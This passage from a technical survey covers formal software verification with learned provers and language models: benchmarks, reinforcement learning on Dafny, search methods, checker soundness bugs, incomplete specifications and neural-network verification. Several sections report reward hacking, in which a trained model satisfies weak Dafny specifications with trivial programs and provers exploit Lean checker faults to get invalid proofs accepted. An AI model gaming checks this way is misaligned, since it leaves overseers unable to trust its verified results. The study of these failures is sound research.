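  ensures s == n * n
{
  var i: nat := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant s == i * i
  {
    s := s + 2 * i + 1;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the specification, and the two `invariant` lines are there only for the proof. The verifier has to check three things:

- Before the loop, *i* and *s* are both 0, so *s* = *i*² and *i* is at most *n*.
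- If *s* = *i*² before a pass, the pass changes *s* to *i*² + 2*i* + 1, which is (*i* + 1)², and raises *i* by 1. So *s* = *i*² is still true. The pass runs only if *i* is less than *n*, so *i* is still at most *n* afterwards.
- When the loop stops, *i* is no longer less than *n*. Since it is at most *n*, it must equal *n*, and therefore *s* = *n*².

Checking an invariant is much easier than finding one, because a true statement may still be useless. For example, *s* is never 2 in this program, since it only takes the values 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on. But "*s* is never 2" fails the second check, because if *i* were 0 and *s* were 1, the next pass would make *s* equal to 2. The loop never reaches that state, but the statement doesn't exclude it. To prove even this weak fact, the programmer has to find a stronger one, such as *s* = *i*².

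This is another form of the cut-formula problem. It is far bigger in seL4, because every invariant must still hold after every request a program can make.

Programs also change more often than theorems do, and a change can break proofs about code that nobody touched. The seL4 developers recorded what some changes cost them:

| Change | Size of the change | Extra proof work |
|---|---|---|
| A request that combines several existing ones | one day to design and program | less than one person-week |
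| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months to design and program | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | less than 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The single-use permissions took a lot of work because they broke invariants that many other proofs relied on. The developers had to find new conditions that held and then repair the proofs. A learned prover that could make such repairs would save work throughout a program's life.

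### Learned provers for Coq projects

Proverbot9001 (2019) learned from the human-written proofs in CompCert. Its neural networks predict a tactic and an argument, which comes from the goal or its assumptions, and a depth-limited search tries the best predictions. With help from outside solvers, it proved 28% of the theorems in its CompCert test set.

In the comparison described earlier, QEDCartographer did slightly better than Proverbot9001 by adding a learned estimate of how far each goal is from a proof. Rango, a later system, looks up similar proofs in the same project as well as useful theorems. Copying from nearby proofs makes sense in software because proofs within a project often follow the same pattern. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports a score of 32.0% for Rango on a different collection of Coq theorems.

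The percentage of theorems a learned prover can prove probably overstates how much work it would save. A software project has many lemmas with short proofs and a few with very long ones, and a search of limited depth is most likely to find the short proofs. A prover that handles a quarter of the theorems may therefore do much less than a quarter of the work.

### Dafny and Lean

A Dafny programmer writes annotations like the invariants above, which Dafny turns into logical statements for an automatic solver, Z3. In the example, Z3 completes all three checks without further help. In Lean, somebody has to write out the induction and choose a tactic for the algebra.

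This makes a large difference to language models. The vericoding benchmark of 2025 gives a model a formal specification and asks it to write a program and whatever proof the verifier needs. Tan reports these results, which also cover Verus, a verifier for Rust programs:

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,161 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
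| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The benchmark's developers used a language model to translate many specifications between the languages, so the three sets are similar but not identical. Tan attributes Dafny's lead over Lean to the solver. That can't be the only reason, because Verus also uses a solver and scores much closer to Lean. The models' training data may also have included more Dafny than Verus, and Verus programs are written in Rust, whose strict memory rules may make them harder to write.

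The solver also has disadvantages. When Z3 fails, the programmer may have to guess which fact it was missing, while Lean shows exactly what is left to prove. Dafny users also have to trust Z3 and the translation into logic, whereas Lean's small kernel checks the finished proof.

### Reinforcement learning on Dafny programs

Tan used Dafny's verifier to reward a 7-billion-parameter language model, which wrote eight programs for each task. A program scored 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it failed both checks or changed the specification.

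The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but the model earned some of this by exploiting specifications too weak to describe the intended task. Tan then had Claude rate the specifications and kept 1,149 of the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks. On these, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097.

A second method worked better. It gave the model up to four attempts at each task, showed it Dafny's error messages after each failure, and rewarded early successes more than late ones. This raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%, though some of the gain may come from having more attempts.

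A shortage of tasks seriously limited Tan, which had only 919 for training after filtering, compared with AlphaProof's 80 million. A weak specification also does more harm here than a mistranslated problem did to AlphaProof, because the model writes the program too and can choose a trivial one that satisfies the specification.

### Longer attempts and cleverer searches

Two experiments from May 2026 tested whether a search program helps a strong general-purpose model verify code in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) used 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. Under the benchmark's original rules, the model gets a few attempts and sees only its last failed version and the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks this way, with five attempts and its reasoning mode off.

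Yao then let the same model reason before answering, keep the whole conversation in context and search Mathlib. It solved 60.3% of the tasks within 10 calls to the model and 95.0% within 50, so most of its ability had not shown under the original rules.

Next, Yao tried to improve on this plain loop with tree search. In the first design, a parent agent chooses a partial proof and sends out several subagents, each with different advice on how to continue. A later design saves the subagents' whole conversations, and the parent chooses which one to continue or branch from. All the versions below could make 50 calls per task:

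| Method | All 423 tasks | The 62 hardest | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 95.0% | 87.1% | 52,000 |
| Search over partial proofs | 67.8% | 32.3% | 75,000 |
| Search over conversations, first version | 81.8% | 45.2% | 57,000 |
| Search over conversations, final version | 88.2% | 72.6% | 55,000 |

The search over partial proofs, the method closest to TacticZero, did worst. Its subagents started without any record of earlier library searches, so they repeated them. They made 11.5 library searches per submitted proof, compared with 5.3 in the first ten calls of the plain loop. TacticZero is designed as if the agent needs to know only the list of partial proofs. A language model can also use its failed attempts and the theorems it has looked up, but this search discarded both.

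The comparison also depends on the call budget. On the 62 hardest tasks, which involve arithmetic with very large numbers, the plain loop had solved 20 after 20 calls and 42 after 30. If Yao had stopped at 20 calls, the final tree search would have been slightly ahead on these tasks, with 22. Yao suggests that tree search helps when a task needs a different approach, and that the plain loop does better when it needs long, uninterrupted work on one approach.

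Tan tested another kind of search, in which GPT-5.3 Codex splits a proof into subgoals, proves each one separately, and splits it again if necessary. The test used 26 Lean tasks that the model had failed in an earlier run:

| Method | Solved, out of 26 | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt with up to five repairs | 12 | $19 |
| One level of splitting | 7 | $58 |
| One level of splitting, with repairs | 14 | $98 |
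| Repeated splitting | 11 | $102 |
| Repeated splitting, with repairs and search tools | 17 | $44 |
| Repeated splitting, with a second agent that reviews progress | 18 | $133 |

Repairs seem to matter more than splitting. Adding repairs to one level of splitting doubled the number of solved tasks, while splitting without repairs did worse than a direct attempt. The most expensive version solved only one more task than a version that cost a third as much, and with 26 tasks that difference could easily be due to chance.

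Tan also ran the recursive system on 42 tasks from VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, after simpler methods had failed to solve them. It solved 7 at a reported cost of $299, or about $43 per solved task. Yao's plain loop solved 96.3% of the full set. These results suggest giving a simple method a larger budget before building a complicated one, though they don't prove that the plain loop is better, because the two experiments used different models.

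The plain loop is also cheap. Yao estimates that running GPT-5.4 on all 423 tasks, with 10 calls per task, costs $65, or about 26 cents per solved task. This assumes ideal caching, where reprocessing the earlier conversation is free, so the actual cost would be higher.

These tasks are mostly single functions, and Yao considers the benchmark nearly saturated. GPT-5.4 may also have seen some of the tasks in training. The cost per task therefore gives little idea of what it would cost to verify a kernel or a compiler.

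### From functions to whole projects

To test something closer to real work, Tan built Dalek-Bench from an existing verification of a Rust cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. A tool called Aeneas had translated the Rust code into Lean, and people had proved theorems about the translation. Tan removed the proofs and kept the statements.

Each of the 190 tasks has one main theorem, and most also have helper theorems that the model must prove. The median task has 10 helpers and the largest has 179. On a sample of 30 tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 3 directly and 5 with search tools. The recursive system had solved 2 when Tan reported the results, but its run had not finished. It often spent its budget on unproductive ways of splitting a proof.

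The scoring understates the model's skill at individual proofs. Suppose a model can prove each theorem with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It would complete a task with 10 helpers about 57% of the time (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57), but the task with 179 helpers only about once in 10,000 attempts. In a real project, people could keep the theorems the model proved and finish the rest themselves.

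Later agents did better on a different test of whole projects. *Vero* (2026) describes 43 Lean tasks, each with several modules, based on existing projects in Dafny, Verus, Coq and Python. An agent has to write the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 tasks, and every agent failed the same 10 in both modes of the test. *Vero* attributes the failures to difficulty organizing a whole project, not to weakness in individual proofs. This is consistent with the seL4 project, where most of the work went into finding invariants that fit together.

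Agents can finish larger jobs when they have an existing proof to follow. Agents took six weeks to move a verified C compiler to Lean, while the 2009 version of CompCert took about 3 person-years. The comparison favors the agents because the compiler, its specification and the main ideas of the proof already existed.

Few of these tests include programs in which several processes share memory. The processes' steps can interleave in a huge number of ways, and a proof has to cover them all. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that benchmarks based on Coq projects consist almost entirely of sequential programs. *Vero* also lacks concurrent protocols, because they are hard to translate into Lean at a moderate size. Human experts also find concurrent software hard to verify, and seL4's multicore version still has no full proof.

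### Who writes the specification

Most of these results measure how well a model satisfies a specification that somebody else wrote. The easiest tests also supply the program. In DafnyBench, for example, the model only fills in missing invariants and other hints. The best score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% when Tan and colleagues repeated the test with newer models.

Writing a specification is a separate problem from proving that code meets it. In VERINA's 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs. Yao's result on the same tasks shows that proofs are no longer the weak point when the specification is given. There is no such evidence for specifications, and they are harder to improve by the same methods, because Lean can give a model feedback on a wrong proof but no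 program can detect that a specification leaves out something the user wanted.

A prover can still remove some bad specifications. The system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* writes Rust programs, translates them into Lean with Aeneas and proposes specifications of what they do. An agent then tries to prove or disprove each specification. The system produced 2,045 programs and 11,533 candidate specifications. A disproof shows that the program and the specification don't match, but a specification that is proved may still be too weak to be useful.

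Another approach is to use an existing program as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents look for a faster version of a program and prove that it gives the same results as the original. They found improvements in single Lean functions and in larger applications translated into Lean, including versions that reorder a computation or avoid building intermediate data. Nobody has to write a new specification, so the agents can work on software that never had a formal one. The proof guarantees only that the new program matches the old one, including any errors the old one has.

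## What a machine-checked proof leaves unguaranteed

If Lean accepts a proof that a sorting program is correct, the program could still fail for any of four reasons. The checker may have accepted an invalid proof. The formal statement may not mean what its author intended. The specification may be accurate but leave out something the user needs. The hardware or the surrounding software may not behave as the proof assumes. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that people have to rely on without proof.

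### Invalid proofs that passed

Some of NanoProof's early successes were invalid proofs. NanoProof worked through Lean REPL, a program that runs one tactic at a time and returns the remaining goals. At the time, the REPL did not use Lean's kernel to check what each tactic produced. Kripner and Straka report that their prover exploited this, finding 12 proofs on the MiniF2F validation set that the REPL accepted but Lean itself rejects. If each was for a different problem, they would have added almost 5 percentage points to the score, more than twice the gain from varying the tactics.

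In April 2025, an update made the REPL check the whole partial proof after every tactic. This stopped the false proofs but caused valid ones to fail. When a proof splits into two branches, the check on each branch counts the other as an unfilled gap, so it can never succeed. Kripner and Straka's interface checks only the piece that the latest tactic added. They also export each finished proof and have Lean check it from the beginning, without the REPL.

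Lean versions before 4.20.0 had a similar fault: one tactic could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, trace at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs to this fault, one in MiniF2F and two in PutnamBench.

A model can learn to exploit a fault in the checker without understanding that it is cheating. Suppose it finds a valid proof of a hard theorem once in 100,000 attempts and stumbles on the fault once in 1,000. About 99% of its accepted attempts will use the fault, and training on them will make the model more likely to use it again. The same trick may also work on many other theorems, including false ones. Harder training problems make this worse because the model finds fewer valid proofs.

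### Faults in the kernel itself

A prover's interface can be wrong even when its kernel is correct. A more serious fault is a kernel that accepts a proof of a false statement, which *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls a soundness bug. One such bug is enough to prove anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it relied on a missing check in how Lean's kernel handled certain data type definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) by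 Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the false proof also exploited a different one in Kumar's copy, which was a week old. Nanoda's developer had since fixed that bug.

This was one of at least five faults that Lean's developers fixed between July and September 2026, each of which allowed a proof of a contradiction. AI models helped to find all five. Release notes from Lean (2026) credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find one, and Lean's September notes credit OpenAI's internal models with three more. Two of the three were in the kernel, and the third was in the runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean runs.

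All five require deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. They matter more when the proof comes from a stranger or from a model trained to produce proofs that the checker accepts.

Checkers with fewer users can be much worse. Linux can run small programs inside the operating system if it can establish that they are safe, and a checker called BCF lets it accept outside proofs of safety. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 bugs in BCF, including memory errors and invalid rules of inference. BCF left 7.2% of the proof steps unchecked on the programs its developers had used to evaluate it. Keel's developers found one bug while proving their own checker correct, when the proof failed for a rule that lacked a necessary condition.

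### Checking a proof again

The usual remedy is to check the finished proof again with a kernel that other people wrote. A model that has learned to exploit a fault in one checker has probably not learned to exploit one in another, provided that the second checker played no part in its training. This argument has limits, because a single proof can exploit two faults at once, as the Collatz case shows.

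Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent, rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's code, but not in the compiler that turns the code into an executable program. The developers therefore also made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler, and proved that it follows the same algorithm.

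The extra checking takes little time for ordinary projects. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. De Moura warns that the external kernels do not yet scale to the largest developments, one of which has over 50 million lines.

An independent kernel also can't re-check a calculation that the first kernel never did. Lean has a shortcut, `native_decide`, that runs a compiled program and accepts its answer. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* used it for a very large search. According to the paper (2026), the result then depends on Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library as well as the kernel. In a small test, an out-of-date compiled library led Lean to accept a contradiction. The paper therefore includes a second proof in which the kernel does every calculation. Mathlib does not accept proofs that use the shortcut.

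### Statements that mean something else

Even a perfect kernel checks only the statement in the file. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*, *b* and *c* can be any natural numbers. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Trying to prove it would soon reveal the mistake, because the statement is impossible to prove.

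Mistakes that make a theorem easier are more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately replaced the equation p + q = n with p + q − n = 0. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the new equation for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks accepted the proof. Among the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, 3 + 3 was the right answer only for 6. More kernels would not have helped, because they would all have checked the same wrong statement.

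Accidental errors are common in the benchmarks researchers use to compare provers. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) corrected over 300 of MiniF2F's 488 formal statements. Sixteen were unprovable, and many others were easier than the original problems.

Ospanov and colleagues also tested pairs of models, with one translating each problem into Lean and the other proving the translation. Lean accepted proofs from the best pair for 77.5% of the test problems. When they gave no credit for proofs of greatly simplified problems, the score fell to 49.2%.

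Another language model is not yet a reliable judge of such translations. For a translator called Herald, an automated judge rated about 97% of the MiniF2F translations correct, while human reviewers accepted only 66%.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and 398 of them came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. The totals count some problems more than once because the versions overlap, and half of the certified findings were axioms in a single benchmark.

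Errors in problem statements can lower scores as well as raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with certified errors, and neither solved any. After they corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Papers also use different versions of MiniF2F, so a gap of one or two points between provers may come from the versions rather than the provers.

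### Theorems about nothing

A theorem can also be true because its hypotheses contradict each other. If no object satisfies them, the theorem holds whatever its conclusion. One problem in the CombiBench benchmark required a repeating word to have no period shorter than *N*, but under the formal definition, every word trivially had a shorter period. No word could meet the requirement, so a prover could derive any conclusion from it.

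*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a simple test for contradictory hypotheses. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory. The test's developers added it after they formalized a statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals. The formal statement had looked faithful when translated back into ordinary language, but two of its hypotheses could not both be true.

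Language models also write statements that are empty in simpler ways, for example by claiming only that some number exists. *Lean-GAP* (2026) searched for such patterns in formal statements of graduate algebra problems and flagged 0.6% to 4.6% of the statements, depending on the model that wrote them. The true rates are probably higher, since the search could find only the patterns on its list.

In a large project, even a low error rate leaves many errors to find. *CompCert4Lean* reports that when agents moved the CompCert compiler to Lean, an audit found 1,091 propositions that had become simply `True`, which Lean can prove at once. The audit came before the main proof work, so the team could repair these propositions. But in the final round of one review, 25 units had no accepted result, and the expert in charge waived the remaining full checks after a limited repair.

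Human review becomes harder as definitions get longer. According to Xena, the Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

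A correct formal theorem doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct either. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compare OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version and conclude that the two arguments don't correspond. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it isn't evidence that the written argument is sound.

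### Specifications that leave something out

A specification can be right in every line and still allow a useless program. This Dafny method promises only that its output is sorted:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The method returns an empty list whatever the input. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so Dafny accepts the program. The obvious repairs leave other gaps. Here are some wrong answers that each version allows for the input [3, 1, 3], whose sorted form is [1, 3, 3]:

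| Requirements | Wrong answer still allowed |
|---|---|
| The output is sorted | [ ] |
| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains the same values | [1, 1, 3] |
| It also contains each value the same number of times | none |

The last version determines the output completely but puts no limit on running time, so a program that takes a year to sort a hundred numbers would satisfy it.

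The model that Tan trained on Dafny programs wrote some programs that exploited such gaps. One task, about packing cowbells into boxes, required only that the answer be at least 0, and the model wrote a program that returned 0. In another, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called that function. Neither program broke any rule that Dafny could check.

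It's hard to say how often models write specifications this weak. The share of tasks that Tan filtered out is a poor measure, because the filter also removed tasks that were too easy. In the VERINA tests, which are a more direct measure, nearly half of o3's specifications were wrong or incomplete. Newer models may do better, but specifications with that error rate need careful review.

### Where verified systems have failed

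Researchers have also tested software that already had proofs. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs and compares the results from different compilers. They reported more than 325 bugs across all the compilers they tested, including GCC and LLVM. Csmith also found wrong-code errors in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, but these came from a part its developers had not verified. Once these were fixed, about six years of processor time found no more wrong-code errors in CompCert, whereas every other compiler they tested had them.

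Csmith also exposed a gap in CompCert's assumptions. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of numbers within instructions. As a result, for programs with very large stack frames, the compiler produced instructions containing numbers too big to fit. The assembler, a separate program that turns instructions into machine code, rejected them.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results:

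| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network, files and clients | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, so the proofs had removed a kind of bug that tests often miss. Most of the bugs were where verified code met unverified code, and Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for those places that could detect 13 of the 16.

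Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, which verifies parts of its code. Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both claims can be true, but a customer runs the whole library and may not know which parts have proofs.

Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stores. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip could change bits in neighbouring rows, and caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A verified program on such a machine can give a wrong result even if its proof, specification and compiler are all correct. Engineers can add memory errors to the model and prove that the program tolerates them, but the new proof covers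 only the errors they thought to include.

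## Proving properties of neural networks

When someone claims to have verified a neural network, the claim may be about the code that trains or runs it, for example that the code calculates gradients correctly. It may be about the network's outputs, for example that they stay within certain limits for every input in some range, or about broader behavior, such as never deceiving a user. Researchers have proved many theorems about code and output limits, mostly for small networks. For broader kinds of safety, they usually have no formal statement to prove.

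### Correct training code

A program trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, which measures the network's errors. It calculates a gradient to find the direction in which to adjust them. Mistakes in this code are hard to notice because the network often still learns, but less well than it should.

In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) built a training system called Certigrad in Lean and proved it correct. Some networks make random choices during training, so the program can only estimate the gradient from samples. Certigrad's main theorem states that these estimates are unbiased, meaning their average over the random choices is the true gradient of the expected loss. On two processor cores, Certigrad took only 7% longer per pass through the data than TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library,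 and the loss fell at the same rate.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, cover much more of modern machine learning. A user defines a network in Lean much as in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of basic operations such as matrix multiplication. The main theorem is about backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients:

backprop(G, x, s) = (D G(x))ᵀ s

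Here *G* is the function that the graph computes, *x* is its input, D G(x) is the matrix of the derivatives of *G* at *x*, and *s* gives a weight to each output. If the only output is the loss and *s* is 1, the right-hand side is the gradient. The theorem states that if every basic operation has a correct derivative rule, backpropagation combines the rules correctly in any graph.

It rules out, for example, a program that loses part of the derivative when a network uses a value more than once. For y = x × x at x = 3, each use of x contributes 3 to the derivative, and the program has to add the two contributions to get 6. If it overwrote one with the other, it would return 3.

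The theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers round their results. TorchLean therefore also includes an exact description of 32-bit arithmetic, with proofs about how each basic operation rounds. Running a network this way is slow. One stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. TorchLean can call ordinary graphics processor code for speed, but the correctness of that code is then an assumption.

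Other researchers have defined networks inside provers. George and colleagues cite a verified tool from 2025 that converts networks into Coq definitions, and a Lean project from the same year on Hopfield networks, an early model of memory. The Lean project includes a proof that these networks settle into a stable state under the usual conditions.

None of these theorems implies that a trained network does what its developers want, since correct code can train a network on bad data or towards the wrong goal. But the definitions are useful for proofs about outputs. Verification tools usually analyze an exported copy of a network, and if the copy handles padding or rounding slightly differently, the proof can be about a different function. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, calculate gradients and prove bounds.

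### Bounding a network's outputs

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This tiny network has two of them:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose both inputs are between 0 and 1. The network computes the distance between them, so its largest possible output is 1. The simplest way to look for a bound automatically is interval propagation, which calculates a range for each value in turn:

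- x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, and so is x₂ − x₁.
- Each ReLU therefore returns a number between 0 and 1.
- The sum is between 0 and 2.

The bound of 2 is valid but twice the true maximum. The two units can never both return 1, but the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same inputs.

Splitting the problem into cases recovers the exact answer. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit returns 0 and the first returns at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the same argument works with the units swapped. One split settles both units here, but in general each unit whose input could be positive or negative may need its own split, which doubles the number of cases. With 20 such units there could be about a million cases, and with 50 about 10¹⁵. The general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth on the hardest examples.

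A cheaper method, called CROWN, encloses each ReLU between straight lines. When *z* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

f(x₁, x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so we get the exact maximum without splitting. For a lower bound, any line *az* with a slope *a* from 0 to 1 never rises above the ReLU. If we choose slopes of 1 and 0 for the two units, the bound is x₁ − x₂, which can be as low as −1. If we choose equal slopes, the inputs cancel again and the bound is 0, the true minimum. A version called α-CROWN searches for good slopes. In deeper networks, the bounds are often too loose even with the best slopes, so the solver α,β-CROWN also splits units into cases.

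### How large the networks are

Solvers of this kind compete every year in VNN-COMP. In each task, they get a network, a property and a time limit, and must prove the property or find an input that violates it. To keep the comparison fair, the organizers run the solvers on hardware of equal cost, and in 2025 participants had to finalize their settings before seeing the final tests, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

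Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest networks and properties, which include these:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when some or all of the 150,528 input values change slightly |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | The image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
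| Predictors of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | The prediction stays in a given range or moves in the expected direction |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The class stays the same for nearby inputs |
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The drone returns to a stable state from anywhere in a given region |

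The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple solver, which tries to find a counterexample and then uses linear bounds without splitting, proved 544 properties. It also ran without a graphics processor and entered fewer benchmarks, so splitting accounts for only part of the difference.

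These scores give little idea of how the solvers would do on a frontier model. The largest language models have trillions of parameters, and even one trillion is about 7,200 times as many as in VGGNet-16, which contributed only 18 tasks. The competition's vision transformers are a better comparison, since language models are also transformers, but a trillion-parameter model is about 13 million times larger. The designers of the vision transformers gave them only two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier.

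Another difficulty, besides size, is describing which inputs a proof should cover. Small changes to an image are easy to describe with intervals because each pixel is a number, but the words of a prompt aren't numbers. The competition's sentence classifier takes 30 numbers that represent a sentence, and a solver can prove that the classifier's answer is the same throughout a small region of those numbers. That region may still exclude sentences with the same meaning and include ones with a different meaning.

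### Where an interactive prover helps

Finding these bounds takes a huge amount of arithmetic, often on thousands of cases at once, and little of the planning that a tactic-based prover is good at. Graphics processors do this arithmetic well, while an interactive prover would be far slower because its kernel checks every step. Solvers therefore do the search, and a prover can check the result.

To make this possible, the solver writes a certificate that records the choices it made. For the two-unit network, the certificate could list the range of each ReLU's input and the line above each ReLU. A checker would confirm that the lines are above the ReLUs and then add them up. It wouldn't have to search for the lines, just as CompCert's verified checker doesn't have to find a register allocation. But if the solver split the problem into a million cases, the checker has to go through all of them.

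Solvers make mistakes, so their answers need checking. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that a property holds can't be tested this way. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring solvers to produce proofs is a longer-term goal.

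TorchLean can already check some certificates from α,β-CROWN. George and colleagues also compared its own bound calculations with an external solver on 30 properties of networks that recognize handwritten digits:

| Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, in Lean | 0 | 6.1 seconds |
| Linear bounds, in Lean | 6 | 22.6 seconds |
| Linear bounds with adjusted slopes, in Lean | 6 | 14.2 seconds |
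| External α-CROWN solver | 13 | 8.4 seconds |

The external solver proved more than twice as many properties in less time, but its results count as TorchLean theorems only after Lean has checked them. Even the six proved in Lean have a weakness, because the program that calculated them used the computer's ordinary rounded arithmetic, which Lean's kernel can't reason about. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors could be exploited to break networks that a verifier had certified as robust.

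### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A proof that treats a network only as a series of arithmetic operations can become very long. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to make proofs shorter by first working out how a network does its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained network produce its behavior.

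They used transformers with a single layer, trained to read a short list of numbers and return the largest. If the numbers run from 0 to 63 and each list contains four, the obvious way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million. A shorter proof is possible because the model attends most to the largest number and then copies that number to the output. Its attention depends mainly on a table of 64 × 64 scores, and its copying on another table of the same size. A proof that uses this explanation can examine about 8,000 scores instead of millions of lists.

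Such a proof gives a lower bound on accuracy, which may be well below the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on models from 151 random training runs. Strategies that relied on more understanding of the model tended to produce shorter proofs. Shorter proofs usually gave weaker bounds, but the bounds were stronger when the explanation matched the model more closely. Researchers can therefore also use the method to grade explanations, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it.

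The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never fits the weights exactly, and a proof has to allow for the largest error the unexplained parts could cause. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each change a score by 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. Without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 1. The problem gets worse when one step's output feeds into the next. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical error instead, but that would no longer give a guarantee.

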